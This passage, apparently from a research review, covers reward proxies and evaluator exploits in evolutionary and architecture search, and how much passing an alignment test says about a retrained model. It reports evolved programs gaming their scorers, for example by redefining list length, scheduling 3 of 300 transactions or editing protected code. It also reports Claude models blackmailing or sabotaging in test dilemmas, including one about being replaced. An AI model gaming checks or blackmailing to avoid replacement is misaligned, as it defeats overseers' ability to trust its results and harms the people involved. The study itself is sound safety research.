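The same reasoning extends to a proxy goal that earns the same reward as the intended one. Evolution strategies would favour whichever goal is more robust to random changes to the weights. That could help if the proxy depends on a delicate trick, but it would do harm if the proxy is the simpler behaviour, such as running to the right in every level, because simple behaviours often occupy more of weight space.

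The earlier multiple-choice experiment, in which the correct answer was always option A, could test this. Researchers would train one copy of the model with each method until both copies reached the same score, then move the correct answers to other options. Abdi, Hoy, Ba and their colleagues compared accuracy and side effects instead, and none of them repeated the conciseness experiment.

Evolutionary search offers no general protection against a flawed score. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to rewrite programs and builds on those that score well. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that, according to users, AlphaEvolve often found loopholes. In one case, it created a new kind of list and redefined the list's length. AlphaEvolve scores individual programs and does not average over noisy copies, so a fragile exploit can score well.

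### Forgetting and drift

Training can also change behaviour that the reward does not measure. Abdi and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on Countdown and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. With evolution strategies, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10% below its best level. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. After 500 steps, evolution strategies had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had.

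Abdi and colleagues tested only one earlier ability in one model. Hoy and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks in turn: Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. They turned off GRPO's KL penalty, so nothing held either method near the original model. When they trained on each task separately, evolution strategies matched or beat GRPO in accuracy, given enough steps.

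The two methods had different side effects. Over the four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. Scores on an instruction-following test rose by 2.2 percentage points with evolution strategies and fell by 1.3 with GRPO. Training with evolution strategies for 300 steps per task instead of 100 made the model lose much more of what it had learned in earlier tasks.

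Hoy and colleagues also measured the KL divergence that each stage of training caused on all four tasks. The average change on the other tasks was 0.53 times the change on the trained task with evolution strategies, and 0.23 times with GRPO. These averages come from three random seeds, and the ratio for evolution strategies had a standard deviation of 0.41, so it is very uncertain. On Countdown, evolution strategies caused the smaller change, which agrees with Qiu and colleagues' finding on the task they trained on.

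### The random walk

Hoy and colleagues explain the large weight changes as a random walk, and most of the derivation needs only the update rule. Take a weight that has no effect on the reward. Its noise is unrelated to Z, so Zε averages zero and has a variance of 1. Averaging over N copies reduces the variance to 1/N, and multiplying by the learning rate makes it α²/N. Successive steps are independent, so their variances add up to α²T/N after T steps. Summing over d weights gives the expected squared length of the whole change:

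α²dT / N

Their model had about 4 billion weights, and they used α = 0.00075 and N = 30. The table compares the length the formula implies with the length they measured after each task.

| Total steps of evolution strategies | Length from the formula | Measured length | Measured length with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.6 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 122.5 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| 300 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
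| 400 | 173.2 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

The formula has no term for the task or the reward, yet it predicts the length to within 1%. Evolution strategies moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO, and nearly all of that movement was unrelated to what the model was learning. Much of it did not hurt performance on the trained tasks. Models with weights partway between the two final sets did about as well as either.

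For behaviour that the reward doesn't measure, the walk works like genetic drift in a gene that doesn't affect fitness. No copy scores worse for losing an unrewarded ability, so nothing corrects the loss. Performance on held-out tests fell about as much when the weights were pushed further in the direction evolution strategies had taken as when they were pushed in a random direction.

Random drift seems more likely to erode an ability than to give a model a specific new goal. The total distance is large because there are 4 billion directions, but the typical drift along any one direction chosen in advance is only 0.0014 after 100 steps. If the reward rises linearly and the slope accounts for all the differences between copies, the useful part of those steps adds up to 0.075 in a single direction. Many tiny changes can together damage an ability that depends on many weights, but many of them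 would have to line up by chance to produce a particular new goal.

The formula also links the number of attempts to the quality of the search. Suppose again that the reward rises linearly and training must make a fixed amount of progress. Because progress is proportional to αT, the squared length of the drift is proportional to d/(NT), where NT is the total number of copies scored. Scoring ten times as many copies would shorten the drift by about two thirds, whether the extra copies go into larger populations or into more, smaller steps. More attempts therefore give this search better guidance and fewer side effects, unlike extra draws in best-of-n.

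### Whether the drift does harm

Ba and colleagues dispute that large weight changes necessarily cause forgetting. They gave evolution strategies and GRPO equal compute and found that evolution strategies moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far, yet largely preserved performance on other tasks. When they reset most of the smaller weight changes to zero, accuracy on the trained task stayed broadly stable. They suggest that the forgetting Abdi and colleagues saw came from overfitting to a small training set of 200 examples. Hoy and colleagues also used 200 examples per task, so their results don't rule out that explanation.

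Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*. They found that when evolution strategies reduce performance on earlier tasks, it often recovers as training continues, and that reinforcement learning can cause the same kind of decline. Their laboratory developed the method that Qiu and colleagues introduced, but Ba and colleagues work elsewhere.

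GRPO can raise a model's accuracy on single answers while lowering its chance of finding a correct answer in several tries. Ba and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics, once with GRPO and once with evolution strategies, and tested it on five other tasks. Its average accuracy with a single answer rose from 37.3% to 39.6% with GRPO and to 38.8% with evolution strategies. The chance of at least one correct answer in 32 tries fell from 74.7% to 73.1% with GRPO, but rose to 76.9% with evolution strategies.

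In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in models with up to 32 billion parameters. On school mathematics, evolution strategies usually overtook reinforcement learning once a model had more than two tries. Reinforcement learning makes the answers that earn reward more likely and can make other correct answers very rare. Its weight changes are far smaller than those of evolution strategies, but unlike a random walk, which has no preferred direction, they can consistently narrow the range of solutions a model produces.

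## Automated search for neural network designs

Neural architecture search is the automated design of neural networks. A program proposes many designs and gives each a score that is quick to compute, and researchers then fully train the highest-scoring design. The score is a proxy for a design's accuracy after full training, which would take too much computation to measure for every candidate. A network design doesn't pursue a goal, so any mismatch between score and accuracy is a flaw in the score. These searches are still useful to study because researchers have run both blind and directed searches on the same designs and sometimes know the true accuracy of every one.

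Most searches design a cell, a small module that the network repeats many times. Each connection in a cell needs an operation, such as a convolution (which detects local patterns in an image), a pooling step (which averages neighbouring values or keeps the largest), or a skip connection (which passes its input on unchanged).

### Three ways to search

Random search and evolution can work on designs much as they do on a network's weights. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) started its evolutionary search with 100 random designs. At each step, the algorithm drew 25 designs from the population, copied the best one and usually made one random change to an operation or a connection. It then trained and scored the new design, added it to the population and removed the oldest member. A design that scored well by luck therefore couldn't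 stay for long. It could survive only through its descendants, which the algorithm trained from scratch.

Real and colleagues ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each, testing 20,000 designs per run. They scored each design by training a small version for 25 epochs (passes through the training data), then enlarged the best ones and trained them for 600. Evolution and reinforcement learning reached similar accuracy, though evolution got there sooner, and both beat random search. Directed search therefore produced better designs when each method tested the same number and the scores were fairly good estimates of final accuracy. But each run used 450 graphics processors (GPUs) for about a week.

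Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, cut the cost to a few GPU days by making the choice of operation adjustable by gradient descent. During the search, each connection applies all the candidate operations at once and blends their outputs:

blend(x) = Σ_o [e^(α_o) / Σ_o′ e^(α_o′)] · o(x)

Each operation o has an adjustable number α_o, and the fraction in brackets is its share of the blend. If three operations have α values of 1, 0 and 0, their shares are 58%, 21% and 21%. The algorithm alternates between two gradient steps. One changes the network's ordinary weights to reduce loss on training images, and the other changes the α values to reduce loss on separate validation images. At the end, DARTS keeps the operations with the largest shares, and researchers train the resulting network from scratch.

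DARTS saves so much computation through two shortcuts. All the designs share one set of weights, so no design gets weights trained for it alone. DARTS also computes the validation loss on the blend of operations, but the finished network lacks most of them.

### Random search as a baseline

Early papers often compared their methods with very few random designs, sometimes only one. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search about as much compute as DARTS and had it abandon unpromising designs early. The best design it found had an error of 2.85% on the CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with published figures of 2.89% for ENAS, a reinforcement learning method with shared weights, and 2.76% for DARTS.

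Another experiment combined random search with shared weights. For each batch of training data, the algorithm picks a random design and updates only the weights that design uses. It then scores many random designs with the finished weights and keeps the best. On a text-prediction task, the winner out of 2,000 designs had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 55.5, compared with 55.7 for DARTS. A repeat with new seeds gave 56.5, so the lead over DARTS may be luck. After 300 epochs, the winners of the two runs had differed by only 0.1 on validation data, so even fairly long partial training did not show which was better.

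Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, compared search methods with an even lower bar, the average random design. On the same text task, random designs averaged 60.13, ENAS 59.88 and DARTS 60.61. On CIFAR-10, the search methods were less than half a percentage point more accurate than random designs. This may be because researchers had already restricted the choices so much that almost any design was good. Yu and colleagues therefore used a benchmark of 423,624 designs with known accuracies. The best design in the benchmark reached 95.06%, but the best one found in ten runs each of DARTS, ENAS and a third method, NAO, reached 93.33%.

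They traced much of the problem to shared weights. Kendall's tau compares two rankings and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. It averaged −0.004 between shared-weight and true rankings for a set of 32 text-prediction designs, and 0.195 for the large image benchmark. A tau of 0.195 means that the shared-weight ranking puts the better of two designs first about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

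### When the score improves and the designs get worse

Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, showed that DARTS can do worse the longer it runs. They built several small search spaces, most of them subsets of the original, which should have made the task easier. DARTS filled its cells mostly with skip connections. In one space, they added an operation that replaces its input with random noise, and DARTS chose it for five of the eight operations in the example cell in the paper.

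The validation error of the blended network kept improving or levelled off during these searches. Every five epochs, Zela and colleagues also took the design that DARTS ranked highest at that point and trained it from scratch, and these designs eventually got worse. In a space of only 81 designs, all of which they had tested beforehand, DARTS's top-ranked design came close to the best one and then got worse from about epoch 40. This decoupling resembles the rise and fall of quality when language models optimize against a reward model.

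Zela and colleagues link the decline to curvature, which is how sharply the validation loss rises when the α values change. Keeping only the strongest operations changes the network abruptly, which can raise the loss a lot if the curvature is high. Across 24 designs in one search space, curvature and final test error had a correlation of 0.87.

### Direction or a bad estimate

*NAS-Bench-201* by Dong and Yang (2020) compares search methods on the same 15,625 designs, each trained in full on three sets of images. Random search, evolution and a reinforcement learning method called REINFORCE each had about 12,000 seconds, roughly as long as the simpler version of DARTS took. These three scored designs by training each one separately for 12 epochs, while the other methods used weights shared across designs. A later rerun, *NATS-Bench* (2020), changed some settings and gave the methods that train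 designs separately 20,000 seconds.

The table shows the average test accuracy of the chosen designs on CIFAR-10. The best possible result was 94.37%.

| Search | Estimate | First results | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Separate training | 93.70% | 93.86% |
| Evolution | Separate training | 93.92% | 94.02% |
| REINFORCE | Separate training | 93.85% | 93.90% |
| Random | Shared weights | 87.66% | 91.05% |
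| ENAS | Shared weights | 54.30% | 93.76% |
| GDAS (gradient-based) | Shared weights | 93.51% | 93.23% |
| DARTS, simpler version | Shared weights | 54.30% | 59.84% |
| DARTS, fuller version | Shared weights | 54.30% | 65.38% |

The fuller version of DARTS accounts for how the shared weights would respond to a change in design. In the first results, both versions produced a cell containing only skip connections in all three runs.

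Switching from separate training to shared weights made random search 6 points worse in the first results and 3 points worse in the rerun. DARTS scored 33 points below random search with shared weights in the first results and 26 to 31 points below it in the rerun. If the effect on random search is a fair guide, the worse estimates from shared weights explain only a small part of DARTS's collapse.

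Shared-weight estimates differ greatly in quality. Dong and Yang found that accuracy after 12 epochs of separate training had a correlation of 0.91 with final validation accuracy. The correlation for accuracy estimated with shared weights was between −0.01 and 0.04 for DARTS, 0.81 for GDAS, and 0.90 for a method that trains the shared weights on designs drawn evenly at random. DARTS probably made its own estimate worse. Once it leans toward skip connections, the convolutions contribute less to the blend and get less useful training, which makes them look even worse. The damage from direction therefore can't be fully separated from the damage from the estimate in such a search.

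GDAS follows a gradient without collapsing. It trains one sampled operation per connection instead of a blend, and came within about one percentage point of the best possible accuracy. ENAS collapsed completely at first but reached 93.76% accuracy after a change of settings. *NATS-Bench* attributes the robustness of ENAS and of random search with shared weights to their last step, in which they sample complete designs, score them and choose the best. DARTS instead takes its design directly from the α values, without scoring it as a complete network.

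Zela and colleagues also compared DARTS with random search using shared weights, taking the best of four runs for each. Random search did better in nine of 12 combinations of search space and dataset. The three exceptions were all in the space with the noise operation, where random search had an error of 8.07% on CIFAR-10 and DARTS 7.20%. In that space, the estimate was misleading enough that random search also chose poor designs.

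Yu and colleagues tested the estimate more directly by giving ENAS and NAO the true accuracies in place of shared-weight scores. The chance that the best design from ten runs would beat the best of ten random designs rose from 7% to 90% for ENAS and from 62% to 92% for NAO. This shows that both methods can use a good estimate, but not that directing the search helps, because random search with the same accuracies could also have picked the best of many designs. In Dong and Yang's results, where random search did have an accurate estimate, evolution beat it by only 0.22 points.

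### Repairs

The simplest repair is to stop the search earlier. Zela and colleagues stop it when curvature grows by more than a third in five epochs, and return the design from before the increase. A worsening validation score can't serve as the signal, because DARTS optimizes that score directly and it keeps improving. Stopping early lowered the average error in all 12 of their combinations. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 4.66% to 3.05% in one space and from 6.95% to 4.17% in the space with noise. The search direction and the type of estimate stayed the same, so much of the harm came from following the estimate too far.

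Another repair penalizes large network weights during the search. Zela and colleagues ran DARTS with four strengths of this penalty and kept the best design. With this repair, DARTS beat random search with shared weights in eight of 12 combinations, so directing the search usually helped once they had controlled the collapse. On the original search space, the repair made no real difference on CIFAR-10, for which DARTS had been tuned, but it reduced the error from 20.6% to 18.0% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories.

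Some repairs to the search worsen the blended network's score but improve the finished network. Zela and colleagues distorted the training images more and more strongly during the search for a network that estimates depth from two camera views. With no distortion, the blended network had an average error of 4.49 and the finished network 3.83. With the strongest distortion, the blended network's error rose to 7.45, while the finished network's fell to 2.33.

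Curvature is an imperfect proxy. *DARTS-* (2020) adds an extra connection during the search, which prevents collapse without early stopping. It found a design with 97.58% accuracy, while DARTS found one with 94.84%, although curvature was similarly high in both searches. *Noisy Differentiable Architecture Search* (2020) also found good designs while curvature was growing. A rule that stops the search at high curvature could have rejected these designs.

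Researchers can also improve the estimate by correcting its batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network using their average and spread. An average and spread calculated across many different designs may suit none of them. *To Share or Not To Share* (2020) recalculated both for each design, which more than tripled the average correlation between shared-weight and true rankings. The paper suggests that earlier reports of poor rankings had skipped this step. Other problems may be harder to fix. In *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020), shared-weight rankings varied widely between runs and stayed far from the true ranking.

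### Language models that propose programs

Language models can now write the candidates, as in AlphaEvolve. Each candidate is a program that may define a network, train one, or do something unrelated to neural networks. An evaluator runs the program and scores the result.

In *Progress over Points* (2025), language models rewrote a program to make it train a language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. They reduced the best time from 175.2 to 172.7 seconds. Some programs cheated by changing the core logic of the experiment. The evaluator therefore supplies its own data, sequence length and loss function, whatever the program specifies.

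In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured how often such searches end in an exploit and whether they beat blind sampling. They tested three evolutionary methods on five tasks with GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, running each method 40 times per task with 200 proposals per run. For blind sampling, the same model wrote 8,000 programs per task from the task description alone.

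On a task of scheduling 300 transactions, one evolutionary method beat blind sampling by 2% when Oved and colleagues counted only programs that scheduled all 300. Without that restriction, the method had appeared to win by a factor of 5.06, with a program that scheduled only three of the transactions.

The table shows how many evolutionary runs ended with an exploit as their best program.

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs |
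|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 3 of 300 transactions scheduled | 3 of 120 |
| Data broadcasting | No data sent | 2 of 113 |
| Data broadcasting | A false price | 2 of 113 |
| Serving a language model | 2% of requests answered | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | No exploit found | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn triangle problem | No exploit found | 0 of 120 |

The last two are geometry problems whose evaluators check that the answer is valid. As in the numerical model, more runs favour whatever scores highest, including an exploit. If each run of the serving task has an 18% chance of ending in an exploit, the chance that at least one of ten runs does is about 87%. Oved and colleagues had to screen out the exploits before comparing the methods.

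An evolutionary search can also build on an exploit it has already found, which independent sampling cannot do. In the worst transaction-scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the score it produced. The published exploit rates cover only the evolutionary runs, so they don't show whether evolutionary search or independent sampling finds a first exploit more often.

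Comparing the methods by number of proposals favours evolution, because its prompts include earlier programs and each proposal therefore used nearly six times as many tokens on average as an independent sample. At equal tokens and with the exploits excluded, evolution was ahead by 5% or less, or slightly behind, in 12 of 15 comparisons. It won by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, where repeated improvements to a good program kept helping. Blind sampling had almost stopped improving at the largest budget while evolution had not, so a longer comparison might favour evolution more. Evolution's lead also depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it led by an average of 30% on the three tasks that were not geometry problems, and none of the winning transaction schedulers was an exploit.

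*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) addresses the spread of exploits with a second AI agent, which reads the code of each candidate that passes evaluation. If the agent judges a program to be an exploit, the search can't use it as a parent. Researchers can also discard exploits afterwards. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules about which parts of a text a language model should keep in memory. The evaluator didn't check whether a program's selection fitted the memory limit, and one program exploited this. Another, at iteration 1,264, changed code that the search was supposed to leave alone, so the researchers reported the best program from iteration 1,073 instead.

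The size of each change also affects how often exploits appear. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes a search for a way to balance work among a large model's experts, the sub-networks that divide its computation. The language model scored well by giving 97% of the experts zero weight. In these experiments, exploits were more frequent and harder to spot when the language model could rewrite whole files than when it could make only small edits. Small edits leave most of a program's safeguards in place, but they probably also make it harder to reach good solutions that are very different from the starting program.

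## Retraining until a model passes an alignment test

In the architecture searches, methods that scored complete designs as a last step held up better than DARTS, which followed the slope of its score without a final check of the finished network. The developer of an AI model faces a similar choice with an alignment test, which estimates whether a model has the goals its developer intended. The developer can keep the test out of training, discard any model that fails and train another until one passes. This is a blind search with respect to the test, and each attempt is a whole training run. Alternatively, the developer can make the search directed by adding a penalty for failing the test to the training objective, so that gradient descent moves the model toward passing.

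### What a pass is worth

In March 2025, the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott argued that these two uses of the same test lead to very different results. Suppose a developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, and a randomly chosen idea produces one 10% of the time. The test correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. A model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

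Each run has an 18% chance of producing a model that passes, so the developer needs 5.6 runs on average and more than ten in 14% of cases. If the runs are independent, the first passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned, no matter how many models failed before it.

Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds after a pass = odds before the test × (share of aligned models that pass / share of misaligned models that pass)

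The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a pass multiplies the odds. Here the odds before the test are 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio is 9, so the odds after a pass are even.

For the second approach, MacDermott assumes that every misaligned model that fails the test has almost the same weights as another misaligned model that passes. Gradient descent can then make a failing model pass by changing its weights slightly, without changing its goal. Almost every model would pass, so the likelihood ratio would fall to about 1 and the chance of alignment would stay near the base rate of 10%. MacDermott considers this result probable but not certain, because the penalty could also affect the path training takes. The 50% figure for retraining, by contrast, follows arithmetically from the assumptions.

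MacDermott compares the two approaches to ways of looking for a French speaker. Stopping strangers and asking each to translate a sentence will probably find one. Putting up a poster with the sentence and offering a prize for a translation will get whoever walks past first, since anyone can look up the translation.

Both methods in this comparison use the same test, but retraining uses more compute, averaging 5.6 full runs compared with one for training on the test. The benefit of retraining depends heavily on the base rate of aligned models and on how well the test distinguishes them from misaligned ones. In MacDermott's less favourable example, 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones. A pass then raises the chance that a model is aligned from 1% to 2%.

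Several weak tests can add up to a strong one if their errors are independent, because their likelihood ratios multiply. If 1% of training runs produce an aligned model, and aligned models are twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass each test (a ratio of 2), a developer would need seven tests to make a model that passes them all more likely aligned than not (56%). If aligned models pass each test 90% of the time, finding a model that passes all seven would take about 118 training runs on average. Tests that tend to make the same mistakes would add much less.

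### Raising the base rate

A published reply to MacDermott accepts Bayes' rule but points out that training on a test can change both the likelihood ratio and the base rate. Such training usually makes a pass weaker evidence of alignment, but it may also make models more likely to be aligned, and the second effect can outweigh the first.

The table compares MacDermott's two cases with three hypothetical ones.

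| Use of the test | Aligned before the test | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Aligned after a pass | Average runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept out of training | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 5.6 |
| In training, goals unchanged | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% | 1 |
| In training, goals somewhat better | 30% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 1 |
| In training, goals much better | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 1 |
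| In training, test still informative | 30% | 99% | 33% | 56% | 1.9 |

Training that makes the test useless has to raise the base rate above 50% to do better than retraining. If the test keeps a likelihood ratio of 3, a base rate above 25% is enough. The reply also considers the case where training makes misaligned models more likely to pass than aligned ones. If 80% of misaligned models and 60% of aligned ones pass, a pass lowers the chance that a model is aligned from 10% to about 8%, so the developer would do better to keep the first model without testing it.

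According to the reply, how close passing and failing models are to each other doesn't settle which effect is larger. If the original objective already prefers one kind of model by ten units of loss, adding one unit for passing the test would change little. Timing may also matter, because if a model's goals form early and persist, a test that any finished model could pass might still have steered training toward good goals near the start. This is plausible because Brown and Young's maze agents kept preferences from their first stage of training.

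Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reaches a compatible conclusion about scores in general. Whether training on a score or selecting by it does more harm depends on both where the score's errors lie and how far the search moves. Wahi also describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised the pass rate on one of an automated judge's criteria from 23.1% to 80.0% without changing the system's precision at identifying defects, which was its actual task.

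The cost of retraining can also favour putting the test into training. In MacDermott's main example, a developer who can afford only three runs has a 55% chance that all three models will fail the test. If the developer releases the third model even when it fails, the overall chance of releasing an aligned model is still 23%, more than twice the base rate.

The reply recommends using a good test on trial runs to learn which training ideas are bad, instead of drawing ideas at random until one produces a pass. Suppose one idea in ten always produces aligned models and the others never do, and that an idea has a 50% chance of being good after one of its models passes. If three models trained with that idea all pass, the chance rises to almost 99%, provided the test's errors are independent between runs. If the test makes the same error about every model trained with an idea, the chance stays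 at 50%.

### When failures are evidence

Attempts are unlikely to be independent in practice, because the ideas on the list may come from the same research community and the models may share most of their data and design. According to the reply, each failure should therefore lower the developer's estimate of the base rate. One commenter on MacDermott's argument expected that either many ideas would work or almost none would. MacDermott agreed that retraining helps only if some ideas work and others don't. Changing just the random seed gives useful variety only if the seed affects which goal the model learns, as it did for some of the maze agents.

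For example, suppose there are two equally likely possibilities: either 20% of runs produce an aligned model, or none do. The average base rate is 10%, as before, and the test is still right 90% of the time. If some runs are aligned, 26% of runs pass. If none are, 10% pass, all of them by mistake. The chance that the first passing model is aligned after k failures is

0.74ᵏ × 0.18 / (0.74ᵏ × 0.26 + 0.9ᵏ × 0.10)

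The 0.18 is the chance that a run is both aligned and passes when 20% are aligned. The equal starting probabilities cancel.

| Failures before the first pass | Chance, before the pass, that any runs are aligned | Chance that the passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 40% | 44% |
| 5 | 27% | 34% |
| 10 | 12% | 19% |
| 20 | 2% | 3% |

A pass on the first attempt is as strong evidence of alignment as it was with independent runs. A pass on the same test after ten failures is much weaker evidence, because the failures suggest that no run produces an aligned model.

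A developer who keeps retraining until a model passes will eventually get one, even if alignment is impossible with the available ideas. Averaged over the cases where alignment is possible and where it is impossible, that model is aligned 35% of the time, not 50%. If the developer stopped after at most five runs, a passing model would be aligned 45% of the time, but 41% of the time no model would pass. Extra attempts do harm here only if the developer ignores how many there have been.

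### The first to pass and the highest scorer

MacDermott's calculation assumes a pass mark, but MacDermott acknowledges that developers usually aim for the highest score they can get and use earlier scores to choose what to try next. As with best-of-n answers, keeping the highest scorer then favours models that the test scores too highly.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example that shows the difference. A language model produces one of three outputs, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their scores under an imperfect reward are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The rare third output is the worst but has the highest score. The same arithmetic applies to three kinds of trained model.

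| Rule | Average number of attempts | Chance of choosing the worst kind | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first, without a test | 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| Highest scorer of 10 | 10 | 18% | 0.81 |
| Highest scorer of 100 | 100 | 87% | 0.47 |
| First to score at least 0.6 | 2 | 4% | 0.88 |

With a pass mark of 0.6, the first model to pass is of the best kind 96% of the time. But if the developer raises the mark to 0.63, only the worst kind can pass, and the developer would have to train about 50 models to find one.

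Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers uses a similar idea. A quantilizer is an agent that chooses at random from the top-scoring share of its options instead of taking the best. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that choosing from the top 10% has an expected cost of at most ten times that of choosing from the original distribution. This is because no option becomes more than ten times as likely as it was.

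The same reasoning limits the risk from keeping the first model to pass. When 18% of independent runs pass, retraining until one does can make any kind of model at most 5.6 times as likely as in a single run. If one run in 10,000 would produce a disastrous model, the chance that the first to pass is disastrous is at most about one in 1,800. Keeping the highest scorer of n runs can make a rare kind of model almost n times as likely, so with 100 runs the risk could reach nearly 1%. But these limits are not very reassuring if most runs produce bad models, and MIRI notes that quantilizers depend strongly on their starting distribution.

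Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-n can eventually make a language model's answers worse, but they did not study training runs. A training run takes far more compute than generating an answer, so developers will seldom do enough runs for the difference to be as large as in the table.

### Testing a model chosen by a test

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) works out how much testing a finished model needs. The paper represents what a developer wants as a large population of specific requirements. Each requirement has a set of cases, a measure of loss between 0 and 1, and a limit on acceptable loss. The developer trains the model on some of the requirements, then tests it on others drawn at random from the same population.

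Suppose a model is unacceptable if it exceeds the limit by more than γ on more than a share ε of the requirements. To keep the chance that such a model passes every test at or below δ, the developer needs

2 ln(1/δ) / ε requirements, with ln 2 / (2γ²) cases for each

With ε and δ at 5% and γ at 0.1, that is 120 requirements with 35 cases each, or 4,200 cases.

This guarantee applies to a model the developer chose before testing. As Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out, a developer who uses the results to choose or modify the model needs either further independent testing or an analysis that accounts for the choice. If a developer trains ten unacceptable models and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. Lowering δ to 0.5% for each model brings the chance that any of them passes back to at most 5%. This correction requires 212 fresh requirements per model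 instead of 120, which is less than twice as many.

The guarantee also does not give the probability that a passing model is acceptable, which depends on the base rate. If 1% of runs produce acceptable models that always pass, and 5% of the others pass too, only 17% of passing models are acceptable. The result assumes that the population of requirements captures what the developer wants, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave as an open problem.

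### Training on cases like the test

Experiments at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, show how a model's score on an alignment test can improve without a matching improvement elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in fictional ethical dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to achieve its goal. They then fine-tuned the model on different sets of examples and measured the rate again.

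| Fine-tuning data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Cases like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of cases, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set with better reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on cases like the test nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the test but did not reduce it on separate automated audits. The low rate of misbehaviour on the test had therefore become poor evidence of how the model behaved in general, much as MacDermott's argument predicts.

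In the test, the model faces the dilemma itself and can act by using software tools, whereas in the advice examples a user faces the dilemma and the model only talks. Yet the model trained on these examples matched the best result on the test with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and it also did better on a wider alignment assessment. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave, the rate on the test was 19%.

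This also supports the reply to MacDermott, because training aimed at good reasoning appears to have improved behaviour beyond the test. But Kutasov and colleagues developed their training data by trying many variants, so the test partly guided their search even when the data contained no cases like it. The wider assessment is therefore better evidence than the test result. They did not compare these methods with retraining until a model passes, and they measured how often models misbehaved, which is only indirect evidence of the models' goals.

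Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on cases like the blackmail test and had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on cases like the test. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiments. After substantial progress on the original blackmail test, Anthropic's later work still found concerning behaviour in new simulated settings.

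Broader training may help by changing which explanation of the examples a model learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model on documents that attributed a set of cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and another copy on documents that attributed the same preferences to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on those preferences. The first copy came to prefer affordable items in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The fine-tuning data fitted both values, and the earlier documents determined which one each copy learned.

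Li and colleagues used the same method on a test in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced. Unlike the test, the fine-tuning data contained only short conversations. Adding documents that explained the intended principles reduced misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, left misbehaviour at 48% in the first model and 14% in the second. The documents may help less when there is more data, because the second model did about equally well without them once it had enough of these conversations.
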